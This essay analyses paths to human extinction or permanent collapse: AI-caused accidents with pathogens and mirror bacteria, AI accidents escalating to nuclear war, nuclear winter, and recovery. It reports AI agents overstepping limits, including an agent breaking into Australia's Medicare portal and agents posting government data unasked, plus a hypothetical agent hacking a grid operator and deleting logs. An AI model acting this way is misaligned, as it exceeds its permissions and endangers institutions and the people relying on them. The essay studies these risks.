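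A more technical complaint is that RAND overstated the need for advanced robots, since an AI could hire people or deceive them into doing physical work. But according to The Sociable, the team did accept human assistance as an alternative to robots. Hired help would also be most useful early on, because an AI would find it much harder to recruit people to kill the survivors once most people were dead and money was worthless.

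RAND's conclusion that extinction would require intention is therefore fairly convincing for the hazards it studied. Intention was necessary because someone had to hide the preparations, keep the process going or pursue the last survivors. But a hazard that did all of this by itself would not need anyone to intend extinction. Extinction by accident is most plausible where a hazard can reproduce, spread to isolated places and continue after its source has gone.

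### Pandemics

A pathogen meets part of that description because it reproduces and spreads without help. An AI system working in a biological laboratory might put speed ahead of safety and release one by mistake, even if its only goal were to finish its experiment.

Accidents in biology can be surprisingly lethal. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes how researchers in the 2000s altered a mousepox virus and unintentionally made a version that killed all the mice exposed to it, even though the mice had been vaccinated. Nielsen also notes that some natural viruses kill nearly every animal they infect in certain species. Near-total lethality is therefore not biologically absurd, but a human disease would also have to spread extraordinarily widely to cause extinction.

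Historical evidence suggests that it would be difficult for disease to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* cites research estimating that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Some people survived even though several diseases struck a population with no previous exposure to them, alongside conquest. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the review, knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path from a natural pandemic to human extinction.

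The risk from engineered diseases is harder to judge because there is no record of them to study. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the chance of full extinction from a biological weapon or engineered agent to be "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. Ord put the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century. The estimates differ partly because Ord's covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, and partly because there is little evidence to constrain them.

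Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario from Gopal and colleagues, in which a disease infects most of humanity before symptoms appear. Isolation would protect far fewer people in that case, because many communities would close their borders too late. But the scenario ends in the collapse of civilisation, and infecting most of humanity is very different from infecting all but a few thousand people.

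Recklessness could therefore be enough to cause a globally catastrophic pandemic, but extinction from a pandemic alone would probably require someone who persistently intended to reach isolated communities. The main way extinction could happen without that intention is through a combination of disasters. A pandemic might kill most people and disrupt the food supply, and then a war or an unusually bad run of harvests might kill many of the rest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks extinction may be most plausible when pathogens act together with other factors. The disasters would not have to be coordinated, but each additional one would have to affect the groups that had survived so far.

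### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. No mirror organism exists, and existing life could not evolve into one because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Scientists might eventually be able to create one in a laboratory.

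In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against creating mirror life, focusing on mirror bacteria. Most of the 38 scientists had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger, and some had seen creating them as a long-term goal.

Their central worry was that the immune system might not recognise mirror bacteria, because it identifies invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resisted being broken into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter through small injuries in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If the body failed to respond to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. They might not need to adapt to a particular host, so they could infect an unusually wide range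 of animals and plants.

The same difference in shape could protect mirror bacteria outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, and most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species with few predators and evolve as they spread. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought even a less versatile mirror bacterium could cause irreversible harm.

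The harm from mirror bacteria could be irreversible because nobody could treat the whole natural world. People might develop mirror antibiotics or crops that resist infection, but they could not use them everywhere the bacteria had spread. Keeping the bacteria in a laboratory would not be reliable either, because accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard.

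One reason to doubt the worst scenario is that many of the nutrients ordinary organisms eat have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, which would struggle to use them. Adamala and colleagues reply that nutrients without handedness are common enough to support growth in many environments, including inside potential hosts. But nobody has observed a whole mirror bacterium competing with natural ones, and much of the case rests on experiments with individual molecules. Scientists also know less about how plants and invertebrates would respond than about how vertebrates would. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and have asked other experts to challenge it.

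They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They also wanted controls on some of the components needed to make them. They did not ask for new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. In 2024 they estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. AI that accelerated biological research could shorten that time.

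Mirror bacteria would weaken the main reason for expecting survivors, which is that some people are isolated. An ordinary human disease usually spreads through contact between people, so an island that turns away visitors has a good chance of escaping it. But if mirror bacteria lived in soil and water and travelled with animals, the island's inhabitants could be exposed even if they met no outsiders and no one was searching for them.

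This makes mirror life the clearest case in which recklessness might be enough to kill everyone. An AI agent might be given the task of producing a mirror-molecule drug as cheaply as possible. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria could plausibly help manufacture such molecules, though they see safer alternatives. An agent that cared only about the drug's cost might use the bacteria anyway, and a factory accident could release them. RAND's requirement that someone intend to cause extinction would not apply, because the bacteria would spread without anyone hiding them or taking further action.

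However, the agent would first have to create mirror bacteria, which would be much harder than anything bioengineers have achieved and would require large investments and many specialised materials. If the agent made no effort to hide its work, people would have many opportunities to stop it, but somebody would have to understand what the project was for and have the authority to refuse.

Even a global release of mirror bacteria might not kill everyone. Adamala and colleagues think countermeasures could offer limited or local protection, and a tiny fraction of humanity would be enough for a viable population. A few thousand people might live in protected settlements with treated water, medicines and resistant crops. But they would need to maintain those defences for generations in a world that had lost many of its plants and animals. If the fears about mirror bacteria are correct, the bacteria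 may be more likely to cause an unrecoverable collapse than a quick extinction.

### Self-copying machines

Carlsmith lists "grey goo", or self-copying machines, alongside pathogens. These machines would share some of the dangerous features of mirror bacteria. An AI might build one for an industrial purpose and fail to make it stop copying itself.

In 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas examined the limits of machines converting matter into copies of themselves. He argued mainly that this process releases heat. Faster copying would produce more heat and be easier to detect, while slower copying would give people more time to respond. He concluded that vigilant authorities could detect all the scenarios he examined early enough to act.

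Recklessness would be enough to kill everyone if somebody had already built a machine that could feed itself and reproduce anywhere on Earth. No such machine exists, and one that needed a factory and purified materials would stop working outside the factory. This hazard is much more speculative than mirror life, which would be a variation on organisms that already survive in the wild. It therefore adds little to any estimate of *e* for systems that people might build soon.

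### When people supply the intention

RAND's condition that some actor must want extinction does not require that actor to be an AI. Nielsen, who works at the Astera Institute, argues that people discussing extinction focus too much on whether AI systems will escape human control. His concern is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people in almost every intellectual task and can act in the physical world. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power it would give to whoever used it.

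He begins by observing that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and computing, but also to nuclear weapons. He then asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and use, and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom calls the possibility that such technologies exist the Vulnerable World hypothesis. A superintelligence might find one much sooner than human scientists would, and it could reduce the expertise needed to use it.

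Obedient AI would not remove this danger. Companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests, but armies and independent developers may want different limits, and people can remove safeguards from a model they control. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that stripping safeguards from an open model cost only a few hundred dollars.

Few people want to kill everyone, but some do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. The cult intended its own members to survive, so apocalyptic groups do not always want extinction. But a group with much more powerful weapons might wrongly believe it could protect itself.

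This route is compatible with RAND's findings but makes them less reassuring. A reckless agent lacks the intention to pursue the last survivors, but a human with that intention could use the agent's abilities. The combination would be most dangerous before the disaster, when the person could plan and the agent could provide expertise. Afterwards, a small group of people, like an AI, would have to find isolated communities all over the world while the infrastructure they relied on was failing.

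Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions can respond to dangers as they appear. Governments can regulate equipment, police can investigate dangerous groups, and AI can help with defence. When industry unintentionally damaged the ozone layer, for example, governments responded with the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen accepts that this approach has usually worked, but he doubts that institutions could adapt quickly enough if superintelligence caused a sudden jump in destructive power. Whether they could depends largely on the speed of that jump and on whether defence improves at a similar rate, and he doesn't estimate either.

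Nielsen also argues that work on making AI obey people can increase the danger. Training models to be more acceptable to users made chatbots more successful, which attracted money to the race to build more powerful systems. This is a reason not to treat obedience as enough to make AI safe. Obedience may still matter, since a system that refuses to harm people and a system that ignores its instructions would pose very different risks. Nielsen agrees that keeping control of AI may well be helpful.

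Nielsen's argument is stronger for global catastrophe than for extinction. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, and he uses "existential risk" as shorthand for disasters that kill hundreds of millions, billions, or everyone. His threshold of 90% deaths would leave about 830 million people. He worries that after so many deaths, failed infrastructure and war could go on killing the survivors.

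## Escalation from an AI accident to war

A reckless agent that breaks into a government's computers could start a war by accident, because governments often have enemies and might blame one of them for the intrusion. The people fighting would then have the hostile intent that the agent lacked. Such a war would undermine two premises of the recovery argument, because the damage would outlast the agent's task and survivors could face intelligent opponents. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which covers nuclear war and five other hazards, also describes how AI could make other catastrophes more likely or worse.

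### How an accident could lead to war

In the simplest route, an AI agent breaks into a foreign network for some mundane reason, and its defenders think a rival state is attacking. Spies and saboteurs also begin by breaking in, mapping the network and hiding their tracks, so the early signs look much the same whatever the intruder wants.

An AI that armed forces used to interpret radar or satellite data could also malfunction and report an attack that wasn't happening. An AI agent could cause the same false warning by tampering with the data for its own narrow purpose. Leaders would have only minutes to decide what to do, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents.

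Automated weapons could react to each other. For example, a software error could send a patrol drone across a border, where air defences lock on to it. The drone's software could treat this as an attack and fire, causing more automatic systems to respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites earlier warnings that machines could act faster than people can deliberate, which would leave nuclear rivals less time for careful signalling. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with trading programs, but an exchange can halt trading for everybody, while nobody has the authority to halt two hostile armies.

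War could also follow an AI accident that everyone understands correctly. If the accident ruined harvests or released a disease, governments might fight over the remaining food or punish the country whose company built the system. Better information would do little to prevent this, since there would be no mistake to correct. Food reserves and continued trade would probably help more. The conflict would develop over weeks or months, so diplomats would have much longer to respond than after a false missile warning.

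### A misread intrusion, step by step

Suppose that an American company's agent is researching electricity prices in Asia while the United States and China are in a military standoff.

1. The agent can't find the figures it needs, so it breaks into the network of a Chinese grid operator. It copies some files, writes a test file and deletes part of the log. The company doesn't notice.
2. Chinese defenders discover the intrusion and trace it to servers in the United States.
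3. Analysts have to judge what the intruder wanted. They can't yet tell a search for prices from preparations for a blackout, and because of the standoff they advise their leaders to assume the worst.
4. China retaliates by disabling computers at an American naval base.
5. The American government, which ordered nothing, sees an unprovoked attack. It responds and puts more of its forces on alert.
6. Ships or aircraft clash, and each side begins to fear losing its nuclear weapons if it waits too long to use them.

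The best chance to stop this comes between steps 3 and 4, before either government has acted. The company would have to recognise the agent as its own and tell Washington, and Washington would have to convince Beijing. After step 4 an explanation would help much less, because the United States would have a real attack to respond to.

Convincing Beijing could be difficult even if the company acted quickly, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have a reason to blame a runaway AI. Complete records of the agent's actions would make the claim more credible, but they might reveal company or government secrets.

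Suppose a detected intrusion could lead to nuclear war in four steps, each with a one in ten chance of happening if the previous one has happened: leaders blame the rival state, they retaliate, the two armed forces start fighting, and the fighting becomes nuclear. A single detected intrusion would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a nuclear war. With a thousand such intrusions a year, the annual chance would be nearly 10%.

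These figures only illustrate how rare outcomes add up. The real ones are probably much lower, since governments routinely spy on each other's networks and no cyberattack has yet led to a war between nuclear powers. But a standoff would raise all four chances at once, so one intrusion during a standoff could be more dangerous than hundreds in a quiet year.

### The Medicare and US government incidents

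In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

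OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. That was 84 days after the AI agent first reached the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public heard about it a few days later.

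Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and ordered an investigation. He was also deeply disappointed by the delay. The government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, codes that let programs request data, though they gathered only public information. Other agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) also reports a claim by Transluce,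 a group that evaluates AI systems, that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The company warned the agencies involved and paused training of its latest models.

These incidents didn't cause an international crisis for several reasons. Australia is a close ally of the United States, and the other agents belonged to an American company and were on American government sites. Little of value was at stake, and Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as "low". OpenAI itself also reported the breach, so Australian officials knew who was responsible as soon as they heard of it.

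The failure to detect the Medicare breach may even have helped prevent escalation, because a government can't retaliate for an intrusion it doesn't know about. The dangerous case is an intrusion that the target notices well before the company does. In the imagined Chinese example, Beijing might have only days to decide how to respond, whereas OpenAI took up to eight weeks to identify the Medicare breach and another four to report it.

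These cases therefore provide little reassurance about rival states. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack if AI agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

### A false alarm in 1979

False warnings of nuclear attack are older than modern AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed many Soviet missiles on their way. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. Officers then checked directly with the radar stations and satellite systems, which had detected no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes. Data from a simulated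 attack had somehow entered the live warning system.

An AI agent could make a similar mistake, since agents have already continued their test behaviour on real computer systems. In 1979 people stopped the escalation by comparing the screens with sensors that the error had not affected. This check might fail if one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, because the same fault could corrupt both the warning and the evidence against it. Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision would help less if everything that person saw came from the faulty system.

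The alarm ended safely, which shows that trained people with independent evidence can correct a frightening error very quickly. But it is hard to know how reassuring this is, because the United States and the Soviet Union were not in an acute crisis that morning. In a crisis, officers might have been readier to believe the screens.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring AI as an adviser in crises. If such an adviser favoured escalation, leaders might be more likely to retaliate for an accident. Researchers have therefore run several experiments in which language models play national leaders.

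*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which each of five models controlled eight simulated countries. All five escalated to some degree, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues found in another experiment that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models.

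This kind of escalation may be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical safeguards to an earlier war game and found that the models escalated substantially less.

Payne, of King's College London, tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led rival nuclear powers and moved simultaneously. On every turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

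The models used nuclear weapons often but rarely reached all-out war. The percentages below are shares of the games each model played:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland. The columns are cumulative, so a game that reached all-out war also counts in the other two.

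The sample was small. If each game a model played against itself counts twice, once for each side, the 14% for GPT-5.2 is two cases and the 7% for Gemini is one.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne warns that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing badly. The mildest thing they did was return to their starting position, which made up 6.9% of their actions.

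The game included something close to an AI accident. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident replaced its choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

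Those two games show that an accident is more dangerous when the players are already close to catastrophe. In both, the accident itself was the final step, so neither shows an opponent misreading a small accident and starting a war over it. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

Real leaders fear for their own lives and families. They have advisers who disagree with them, generals who may hesitate, and, in many crises, time to telephone the other side. Payne's models had none of these. Every game also produced a winner, so a compromise that left both sides a little unhappy could not count as success. A model might also treat nuclear war lightly because it recognises that it is playing a game. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Payne's percentages are better read as evidence about the advice a leader might get from such a model, particularly with a deadline approaching,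 than as forecasts of what governments would do. Newer models may behave differently.

### Warning the other side in time

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

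This was a change from their earlier talks. In 2024 an American delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland to discuss AI dangers, but the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes their renewed interest to alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

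A channel between Washington and Beijing could help at the point where the imagined intrusion was easiest to stop, because Washington could tell Beijing that a company had lost control of an agent, and the two could compare records before either retaliated. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose of the talks was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

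Much of the detail of the planned US-China AI incident channel is still missing. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both countries' leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

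Triolo's point about domestic reporting seems especially important. Governments can't use a hotline to share what a company hasn't noticed, so a hotline would have been useless for most of the 84 days in the Medicare case. Companies would need to monitor their agents as they work and keep records that the agents can't alter.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. Even a good channel between these two countries would not help in an incident between, say, India and Pakistan. It would also help little with a fight over food or a false missile warning, where independent sensors have to provide the evidence within minutes.

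### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Besides the danger from the explosions, soot from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, cooling the Earth and damaging harvests even in countries that weren't involved in the war.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would go without food after a nuclear war. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use about 100 small weapons and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The explosions kill about 27 million people, and about 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. With 500 larger weapons and 47 million tonnes of soot, those numbers rise to about 164 million and 2.5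 billion. In the worst scenario, a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons and 150 million tonnes of soot kills about 360 million people directly and leaves about 5.3 billion without food. The researchers assumed in every scenario that international food trade stops.

In the worst case Xia and colleagues studied, the war and famine would kill about 85% of people. The same share of today's population of 8.3 billion would leave about 1.2 billion survivors. Subtracting their death toll directly from today's population leaves about 2.6 billion, which is too high because they used the population of 2010, about 6.7 billion in the countries they studied.

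The main dispute is about how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a long-running split between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly don't. Both groups largely accept that a great deal of soot at that height would cool the planet.

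Ross thinks that the weapons laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists. He argues that institutions that benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy don't welcome findings of severe cooling, because such cooling could ruin the country that launched a nuclear first strike and so would make a first strike less credible. This is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show how high smoke rises. Ross accepts that many uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study in 2027.

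The US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four scenarios for future research, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The committee did no modelling of its own, didn't estimate how many people each war would kill, and didn't cover radioactive fallout, which was outside its remit. It found large gaps in what scientists know at almost every stage, including how much material in a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise, and how quickly rain would remove it. These uncertainties accumulate, so the effects on society are the hardest to predict.

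The committee's findings give some reason to think that the worst famine estimate is too high. The largest war it considers involves fewer than half as many warheads as the American–Russian war that Xia and colleagues modelled, and the committee thinks countries are more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. But a smaller war could still cause much of the cooling. The National Academies note that once smoke is thick enough, adding more may make less difference to how much sunlight gets through.

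### From global catastrophe to permanent loss

Any of the larger scenarios would be a global catastrophe, because each would kill far more than a tenth of humanity, but none would come close to causing extinction. Even 1.2 billion survivors would be hundreds of thousands of times more than a viable population might need. RAND likewise found in 2025 that there was no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

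A nuclear war could still be existential if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. The war would destroy factories, ports and power stations just as a famine left people in desperate need of them. States that survived the explosions might break up as people fought over food. Almost all the non-recovery probability, *r*, would therefore come from *c*, the chance that the survivors never rebuild.

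Further weapons could raise *e*, the chance that no viable population survives. A government that feared defeat might release a pathogen it had never intended to use, or deploy an untested AI weapon. But governments at war usually want their own populations to survive, and they gain nothing by killing people on neutral islands, so extinction would probably require a weapon that spread much further than its users intended.

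## Whether civilisation could be rebuilt after a collapse

When a disaster leaves many survivors, whether it becomes permanent depends mainly on *c*, the chance that they never recover. To recover, they would have to stay alive through the first decades, keep or regain farming and working states, and then regain industry. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances of success at each step, given success at the steps before it, then:

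*c* = 1 − *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

With invented chances of 99%, 95% and 80%, *c* would be about 25%, mostly from the failure to regain industry. So *c* can be quite high even when there is a very strong case that people would survive a collapse.

Few people have studied how civilisation could recover from a collapse. No university has a department for the subject, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, and Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. People disagree about how likely recovery is, and this affects what they choose to work on. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* describes some people who want to make preventing collapse a top priority, and others who think recovery is already so likely that the effort should go to preventing extinction and dystopia instead.

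### Surviving the first decades

In 2020 Rodriguez asked how likely people would be to die out within about a generation of a collapse. By collapse she meant that industrial food, water and power, along with transport, telecommunications and government, failed almost everywhere for more than six months. She considered three disasters:

| Share of people killed | Initial survivors | Other damage | Her guess at the later low point | Her view of extinction |
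|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 to 100 million | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the case where half of all people die at first, only between one in 40 and one in 400 of the survivors would live through the hunger and fighting that followed. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in this case, and a commenter on her analysis thought such a collapse made no sense. With half of all people dead, the rest would need only half as much food, and half the workforce could easily harvest the main crops already in the fields. Farming is also a small part of the modern economy, so many people could switch to it from other work.

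Her optimism about survival depends heavily on a "grace period", when people could live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores while they learned to feed themselves. She estimated that these supplies would last billions of people several months to a year. After violence and hunger had reduced the population, they might last the survivors a decade or more. For the 90% case, she assumed that the disaster destroyed 55% of the supplies, because about that share of people live in countries with nuclear weapons or in nuclear alliances.

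These figures are very rough, as Rodriguez says. She assumed that people would eat the food before it spoiled, which would require them to share it out in a sensible order even while fighting over it. If they didn't, the grace period could be much shorter. On the other hand, she left out livestock and possibly grain meant for animals.

Many people wouldn't need the grace period. Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow most of what they eat. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest still had the land and tools they needed, at least 50 million people could keep farming.

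People from cities would find it harder to survive. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 members of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that modern survivors would have better information. A popular survival handbook she checked contained almost all the knowledge that would have saved Henrich's explorers. But hunting a seal takes practice as well as instructions, and a beginner might have only a few months to learn.

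Rodriguez thinks many groups of survivors would find one another within a generation, even if 99.99% of people died. If survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She expects the search to be easier than that because survivors would be drawn to rivers, roads and abandoned cities. They might avoid each other for fear of disease, but she doubts that thousands of separate groups would all do so for decades.

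### How independent the survivors would be

Rodriguez tested her conclusions with a simple calculation. If there are *g* separate groups and each has a probability *q* of dying out, then the chance that all of them die out is:

*q*^*g*

If 800,000 people survived in 800 groups of 1,000, the chance of every group dying out would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.99⁸⁰⁰), even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out. With 80 groups of 10,000, the chance of losing them all would rise to 45%, though Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups of that size. If each group's chance of dying out were 90%, the highest figure she finds believable, the chance of losing all 80 would be about 1 in 5,000.

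The formula works only if the groups' fates are independent. A drought in Argentina has little effect on people in Tasmania, but a nuclear winter or a pathogen that stayed in the soil would affect both. If some shared condition had a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her figures too low. Her argument is therefore much stronger for a disaster that ends than for one that continues to spread.

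She also assumes that a group needs only 100 to 1,000 people to be viable, well below the median for other species in the conservation research. The assumption matters little in the 50% and 90% cases, but it could matter a lot when a few thousand people are left. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

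Rodriguez says she spent no more than ten hours on any one question, and about an hour on whether natural disasters could kill the remaining survivors. Her analysis is still a good reason to think that a collapse with hundreds of millions of survivors wouldn't lead directly to extinction, because many of her assumptions could be wrong without changing that result. It is much weaker evidence about a collapse with only tens of thousands of survivors.

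### Hanson's model of social collapse

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) worries more about what happens after the initial damage. He defines social collapse as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the event that triggered it. Modern production needs electricity, transport, water, medicine and many other specialised systems, and a long enough failure in one can bring down the rest. Cooperation suffers too. A judge who normally refuses bribes may take one when his life is at stake. Other people then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop planting or building anything that thieves could take.

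Hanson models disasters with a power law, in which the chance that an event's severity *S* exceeds some level *s* is:

P(*S* > *s*) = *k* × *s*^−α

Hanson uses an α of 0.41 for deaths in war. A war ten times as deadly is then only about 2.6 times rarer, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest wars. But no war has killed most of humanity, so he had to guess how the pattern continues at that scale.

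If everyone is about equally vulnerable, deaths rise with severity until nobody is left. On this assumption he gets roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. If people differ greatly in their ability to survive, the number of deaths *D* in a total population *T* might instead follow:

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

In this version of the model, an event whose severity equals the whole population kills half of it, and one 99 times as severe kills 99%, so the last survivors are very hard to kill. The annual chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people, which Hanson treats as extinction, is then about 1 in 500,000.

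The two versions differ by a factor of about 500, and no data exist to choose between them. Neither annual figure is very reliable, and Hanson calls the analysis "very crude". But the comparison shows that it matters how much people's vulnerability to a particular hazard varies. People on remote islands would be much safer than city dwellers from a war or an ordinary pandemic, so the version with varied vulnerability fits those hazards better. The other version might be closer for mirror bacteria that lived in soil everywhere.

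In Hanson's model, only one in 50 people who live through the largest disasters survives the social collapse afterwards. If 800,000 people survived the disaster itself, that would leave 16,000, which is close to Rodriguez's guess of tens of thousands. Hanson describes the part of his model that separates direct deaths from later ones as speculative, which weakens the support this agreement gives to either estimate.

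Rodriguez and Hanson disagree more about what survivors could do next. Rodriguez expects them to learn from books and use abandoned goods. Hanson expects a very small population to start again with hunting and gathering, because 100 people can't support industry and perhaps not even farming. Their machines would soon break down, and most of their books would describe work they had too few people to do. He suggests stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools.

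### Keeping or regaining farming

After most of the disasters that Rodriguez studied, some people would still be farming, so nobody would need to reinvent it. If farming did disappear, it would probably return. People in several parts of the world independently began to domesticate plants after the last glacial period ended, about 11,700 years ago, which would be a remarkable coincidence if farming required a very unlikely discovery.

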